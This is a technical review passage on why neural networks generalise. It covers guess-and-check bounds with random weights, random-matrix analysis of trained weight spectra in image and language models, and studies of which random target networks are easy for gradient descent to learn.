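*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that guess and check generalises if a sufficiently narrow network could produce the labels. The randomly drawn network can be much wider than that, and the inputs can follow any distribution.

Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target exactly. Such a network fits any training set, so guess and check usually stops within about 1/p guesses. Now consider a network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The probability that it nevertheless labels N random examples correctly is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). The probability that any of the first 1/p guesses is such a network and fits the examples is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. The exact theorem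 guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given more than

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε

examples.

The remaining step is to show that p is not too small. Suppose each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, one of which is zero. The target has d inputs, k hidden neurons and no biases, while the learner has m hidden neurons. The learner computes the target if k of its neurons copy the target's neurons and the other m − k have output weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can take any values. This fixes only dk + m weights, so p is at least Q^(−(dk + m)).

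Suppose there are 100 inputs, the target has five neurons and the learner has 1,000. Only 1,500 of the learner's 101,000 weights then have to take particular values. If Q is 16, about 42,000 examples are enough for an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent probability. The same kind of argument applied to all 101,000 weights would require 2.8 million examples.

The saving is smaller in deeper networks, because each neuron that copies one of the target's must have zero weights from all the spare neurons in the previous layer. If each neuron has a trainable scale, as in batch normalisation, setting one scale to zero switches off a whole neuron. With 100 inputs, and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each in the learner and ten each in the target, the count is about 12,000 weights without scales and 5,100 with them, out of more than a million.

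Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound could account for ResNet-50's test error of about 25 per cent on ImageNet only if some network with one-twentieth as many channels per layer, and just 159,000 weights, labelled every image correctly. No known network of any size does so, and according to the paper, none has reached zero test error even on handwritten digits. A version of the theorem allows the smaller network to make some errors, but it needs more training examples.

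### What the theorem implies about gradient descent

The theorem concerns how many examples guess and check needs, not how long it takes. A parity of five bits out of 100 requires only six hidden neurons, so by the same count, guess and check with 1,000 neurons could learn it from about 45,000 examples. But the theorem allows for as many as 10¹⁹³⁵ guesses. Gradient descent is much faster, but under uniform inputs it should need around 100 million examples, one for each step.

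The hardness theorems imply, under their cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can always sample uniformly from the networks that fit the data, because such an algorithm would learn every narrow network. Gradient descent therefore cannot behave like random sampling on every task, and the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found between the two must depend on the data.

How well guess and check generalises can also depend on the architecture, as Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. They studied the task of recovering an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. The learner represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, in some cases with an activation between them. As these weight matrices get wider, guess and check gets worse, until it predicts new measurements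 no better than a random network that ignores the data. Gradient descent is known to generalise well on this task.

The Gaussian-process limit helps to explain this failure. Without an activation, the entries of a very wide product of random matrices are almost independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting some measurements gives no information about measurements in perpendicular directions. However, when Alexander and colleagues normalised the product and used no activation, guess and check improved with depth until it generalised perfectly. A product of many such matrices is usually close to rank one, so it already has the kind of structure the task requires.

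### Testing larger training sets

Guess and check is infeasible for hundreds of images, but its result can be estimated without running it. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko did this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) for convolutional networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1. They used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They estimated how many networks have each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it for all combinations to be visited about equally often. Some runs took more than three weeks.

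The table shows the test accuracy of their smallest network on ten classes of handwritten digits. The random networks fit all the training labels.

| Training images | Random networks | Stochastic gradient descent | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets. In many of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, typical networks with a low training loss did at least as well as trained ones.

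Between 30 and 300 images, the gap narrowed for all three networks on both digits and pictures of clothing. Between 300 and 600 images, however, the gap for stochastic gradient descent widened slightly in three of the six cases. The conclusion also depends on how one measures the advantage. In the table, random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on digits, but fell for all three on clothing. Networks with ordinary continuous weights might behave differently.

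### When simple functions are the wrong ones

Not all networks are biased towards simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured how rapidly the outputs of random networks with various activations varied across the input space. ReLU networks almost always computed slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or weight scale. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the functions became much more complex as the weights or depth increased. Normalising each layer's signals removed the effect of weight scale, and skip connections kept the functions simple at any depth. Layer width had no effect.

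Teney and colleagues also reproduced the results of Chiang and colleagues with an ordinary network, but could not do so with one built to give all frequencies equal weight. Random weights that fit the data therefore generalise well only if the architecture favours suitable functions.

An architecture that favours simple functions can be unsuitable if the target is complex. In one test, the inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on their sum modulo 10, 7 or 4. The label changes more rapidly with the sum when the modulus is smaller. ReLU networks learned only the version with modulus 10. They could fit the training labels for the other two, but did not generalise. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions when the signals entering the activations were scaled up by the right amount.

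*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that explanations based on simplicity lack a proof that simpler individual models generalise better. Classical learning theory proves such a result only for classes of models. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues partly fills this gap, but it depends on how likely a random network is to compute the target rather than on simplicity itself. The two are related only if the target is simple in the way the architecture favours.

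A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network to learn the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of digits next to a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour's intensity predicted the label. Networks that favoured very simple functions relied on the colour. Those that favoured functions of medium complexity recognised the digits most accurately, and those that favoured more complex functions were less accurate.

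## Do trained networks resemble random ones?

Theorems about random targets apply to practical networks only if training preserves the properties that the proofs use. Researchers can check this by examining trained weights or by testing how easily a newly initialized network learns a trained network's function. In most of the work in this section, the random weights are a network's initial weights, which researchers compare with its trained weights. In one set of experiments, the random weights belong to the target network. The inputs are images, text, random bits or Gaussian numbers, none tailored to the weights.

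### How much of a trained layer still looks random?

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values are the amounts along a particular set of perpendicular directions, the singular vectors. If a large matrix has n rows, m columns (with m at most n) and independent entries of variance σ², nearly all its singular values lie between

σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n(1 + √(m/n)).

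The singular values of a random weight matrix fall within a limited range, where they follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a 512 × 512 matrix with Xavier weights, the range is 0 to 2. Singular values outside the range are a sign that training has added structure.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 images. Most singular values in its second hidden layer still followed a slightly modified version of the law, and only a few were larger than it predicts. The entries of most singular vectors also looked like Gaussian noise. The only exceptions were the vectors with the largest singular values, which probably hold most of what the layer learned.

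Training may hardly change the individual weights. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (2020), Jesus, Antunes and colleagues set some of the initial weights between two hidden layers to zero so that the others formed the letter "a". With 512 neurons per layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the training data, and the network learned as well as one without it.

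Small changes to the weights can still alter a layer greatly if they are coordinated. A typical Xavier weight in a 512 × 512 matrix has size 0.044. If training added 0.006 to every weight, each would change by only about a seventh of that size, but the combined change would have a singular value of 3.1, well outside the range for a random matrix of this kind.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared a fully trained network with one whose first two layers stayed random. On CIFAR-10, the fully trained network reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and the other reached 46 per cent. When they removed singular values that made up 80 per cent of the total in those two layers, the fully trained network still reached 50 per cent, while the other fell to chance. Training had concentrated the useful information in a few directions, whereas the random layers spread it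 over many.

A network whose weights look random may still have learned something. Thamm and colleagues point out that if a network perfectly copied a random target network of the same architecture, its weights would look random even though they contained everything there was to learn.

### Measurements on language models

Staats and colleagues also examined the language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In a transformer, the query matrices help determine which words each word draws information from, and the attention-output matrices mix the gathered information. In all three models, the query matrices departed clearly from the Marchenko–Pastur law, while the attention-output matrices stayed much closer to it.

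The singular vectors whose singular values fell outside the random range tended to match the main directions in which a layer's inputs vary. In one BERT layer with 768-dimensional inputs, the cosine between such a vector and its best match was above 0.5. For random directions, the best of 768 cosines would typically be about 0.12. In Pythia, such matches appeared within the first 1,000 training steps.

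Removing the largest tenth of the singular values damaged Pythia's predictions the most. But in the layers that process each word separately, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. Training can store information by shrinking a direction as well as by stretching it.

Longer training makes some matrices less like random ones. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter models on between 20 billion and 400 billion tokens (word fragments). After 20 billion tokens, the large singular values had begun to form a tail that roughly followed a power law. This agrees with the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, although Thamm and colleagues had found no true power law in most of the image networks they tested. After 100 billion tokens, the distribution of the attention matrices' singular values had developed several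 narrow peaks that neither this theory nor the Marchenko–Pastur law describes.

Borodin and colleagues then trained the models further on specialised text, such as mathematics. The singular values barely changed, and restoring the original values in a specialised model did not affect its quality. The model had adapted by changing its singular vectors, so comparing only singular values can miss much of what a network learns. Some of the patterns are still widespread. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports similar trends across layers in GPT-2-style models that differ in size, language and training text.

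It is less clear whether these departures from randomness make networks better. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) derived a measure of quality from the weights of the last layer alone. Lower values should mean a better network, and the correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, random rankings would produce a correlation at least as negative about 9 per cent of the time for the Pythia result and 5 per cent for the Qwen3.5 result. The measure also failed for vision transformers and for networks that used dropout before the last layer.

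With the constant that Wilson and colleagues recommend, the measure depends only on how unequal the singular values are, and it is lowest when they are all equal. An untrained layer can therefore score very well. For a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the ordinary mean of the squared singular values exceeds their geometric mean by only 15 per cent, where the ideal is zero. The measure may help to rank trained networks, but it does not show that trained networks perform well because they differ from random ones.

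### Random weights with learned directions

A trained network may still resemble a random network whose weights come from a different distribution. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, tested this by replacing trained weights with new random draws:

1. For each layer, measure the covariance of the trained neurons' incoming weights, which describes how the weights vary together.
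2. Draw new neurons for the first layer from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance.
3. Find the rotation that best aligns the new layer's outputs with those of the trained layer.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariance to match, draw its neurons, and continue through the network.

The rotation is necessary because the next layer's weights are fitted to the particular neurons that feed it. On CIFAR-10, the redrawn networks were about as accurate as the trained ones when the networks were wide enough, so each neuron's exact weights mattered little once the covariances were right. The experiment used networks with fixed filters for spatial patterns, and Guth and colleagues consider the Gaussian model too restrictive for trained networks in general.

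The learned covariances had low rank, so the weights varied mainly along a few directions. Xavier weights vary equally in all directions, and the approximation scheme for random targets relies on this to keep every neuron's weighted sum at a steady size. The scheme's guarantee therefore does not automatically extend to networks with learned covariances, even if their weights are otherwise random.

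### How easily does a fresh network learn the same function?

Networks trained on the same data from different random starts can end up computing nearly the same function. In the digit experiment by Mingard and colleagues, the average test error was 1.88 per cent. Two networks disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, so on average they agree on at least 96 per cent of the test images. A new network trained only on the original labels can therefore learn most of a trained network's function, but this does not show that it could also learn the trained network's mistakes.

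By contrast, the learners that Das and colleagues trained on random targets did no better than guessing when the targets were deepest. Those targets were much deeper than the digit networks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of random weights from the effect of depth.

Random targets with one hidden layer also vary in difficulty. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) compared Gaussian targets with two designed kinds. In one kind, the neurons' weight vectors point in very different directions, and half the output weights are +1 and half are −1. In the other, every weight vector lies within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, and every output weight is +1. The targets had 2 to 16 inputs and 2 to 16 hidden neurons. For each target, 50 learners with different random starts trained on 10,000 Gaussian inputs.

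In almost every setting, learners matched targets with spread-out directions most often, Gaussian targets less often, and targets with similar directions least often. Spreading out the directions without mixing the signs, or mixing the signs without spreading out the directions, made the targets only slightly easier than the hardest kind. However, a run counted as successful only if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. A learner could miss this threshold and still predict well, so these success rates measure how often training recovers the target exactly.

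### Are trained networks easy to learn because training found them?

Training may act as a filter, since it only produces functions that gradient descent can find. Some settings of the weights implement the decryption functions used in the hardness proofs, but a training run would practically never end at one. If training does filter functions this way, a newly initialized network should easily learn the function of a trained one, even if the same architecture can also represent much harder functions.

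Jesus and colleagues found some support for this idea. When training succeeded, the weights always ended close to their random initial values. In networks with fewer than about 300 neurons per layer, the weights eventually jumped far from those values, and the loss rose sharply at the same time. They hypothesize that gradient descent can find good solutions only near where it starts. But all these networks had two hidden layers and used the same learning rate. The jumps came from steps that overshot, so smaller steps might have prevented them.

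The filter can explain why successful networks compute learnable functions, but not why so many useful tasks have learnable solutions. People may also abandon tasks on which training fails, which would make practical tasks look easier than they are. Measuring this effect would require a record of both failures and successes.

### Structure in the data

Practical tasks may be easier because parts of the solution are already visible in the data. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, call one form of this property "local correlation". Their target functions are binary trees of logical gates, each combining two bits. Local correlation requires every gate that affects the answer to correlate with the final label by more than the label's own average.

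For example, take four uniform bits, written as +1 for true and −1 for false, and the target

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄).

Each input has a correlation of 0.375 with the label, and each AND gate has a correlation of 0.625. The label's average has a magnitude of only 0.125, so the condition holds. If we keep the same inputs and tree shape but replace all three gates with exclusive-or, the target becomes a parity and all of these correlations are zero.

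Under this condition, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient descent can learn such trees efficiently, one layer at a time, when the bits are independent and none is almost constant. They also trained an ordinary network with 128 hidden neurons on the parity of 5 bits out of 128. Training failed when the bits were uniform, but the network learned the parity perfectly when each bit was +1 with probability 0.6. With this bias, each relevant bit has a covariance of only 0.0015 with the label.

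If this explanation is right, training should fail when we remove the correlations but keep the architecture and the target function, as it did in the parity experiment. The explanation also fits deep random sign networks, whose early neurons are almost uncorrelated with the label. Its link to real data is weak, because the proof assumes the correlations instead of measuring them in images or text. The network in the proof also has the same tree structure as the target, so training doesn't have to find which bits to combine.

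### Agreement between the starting weights and the target

A target may also be easy to learn because some of the learner's random neurons happen to resemble the target's. The tangent-kernel theorem of Malach, Kamath and colleagues shows that some initial agreement is necessary under certain conditions, but not that more agreement always makes learning easier.

Sandbrink and colleagues measured how closely the learner's neurons matched the target's. They paired each target neuron with a different learner neuron, scored each pair by multiplying the two output weights by the inner product of the two weight vectors, and chose the pairing with the highest total score. For a given target, learners that started with a higher total were more likely to recover it. Randomly drawn neurons tend to point in different directions, which may be why they match targets whose neurons are also spread out better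 than targets whose neurons are all alike.

The starting point matters because a badly matched neuron can move its boundary outside the data. The neuron is then always on or always off, and the boundary may never move back. When the target had a single neuron, no learner whose output weight started with the wrong sign recovered the target. Training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly reduced these failures, because the signs could then change before the boundaries left the data.

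Agreement can't be the whole explanation for difficulty, because as the number of inputs grew, initial agreement shrank towards zero but recovery became more frequent. Agreement also predicted no better than chance which learners would get stuck with all their boundaries inside the data. These networks had at most 16 target neurons, so it is uncertain how much the findings apply to large networks.

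Agreement also depends on the inputs. Biasing the input bits makes randomly drawn neurons correlate more strongly with a parity, so the same experiment can support both this explanation and the one based on data structure.

### Easy and hard targets in the same class

The trees of small tables in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* can represent any logical formula that uses each input at most once, including the AND/OR formula above and the parity of the same bits. Since the class contains all the parities, no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn every target in it. Any explanation of why training succeeds must therefore depend on the target or the data as well as the architecture.

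The paper proves that, for every target the tree can represent exactly, a local minimum is also a global minimum if no weights with a smaller norm compute the same function. If this condition holds at the start of continuous gradient descent, it holds throughout. When it holds, bad local minima cannot explain the difference between the hard targets and the easy ones.

Flat regions are a more plausible cause. Any point where the gradient vanishes but the loss is not minimal must leave part of the model's capacity unused. For parity, one such point has every table entry equal to 1/2. The loss is very flat around it because predictions cannot improve until every input influences the output.

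If one input correlates with the label, the loss can fall much faster near the same starting point, because changing only the tables between that input and the output is enough to reduce it. A balanced tree with 128 inputs has seven such tables, so the loss can fall at least as fast as the seventh power of the distance from that point. For parity, it can fall no faster than the 64th power.

The paper conjectures that other hard targets create similar flat regions, but it does not prove that gradient descent gets close enough for them to slow it down. The theorem about local minima also depends on the tree structure, the squared error and the exact average loss. It does not apply to ordinary ReLU networks, and many of the small learners that Sandbrink and colleagues trained ended up in bad local minima.
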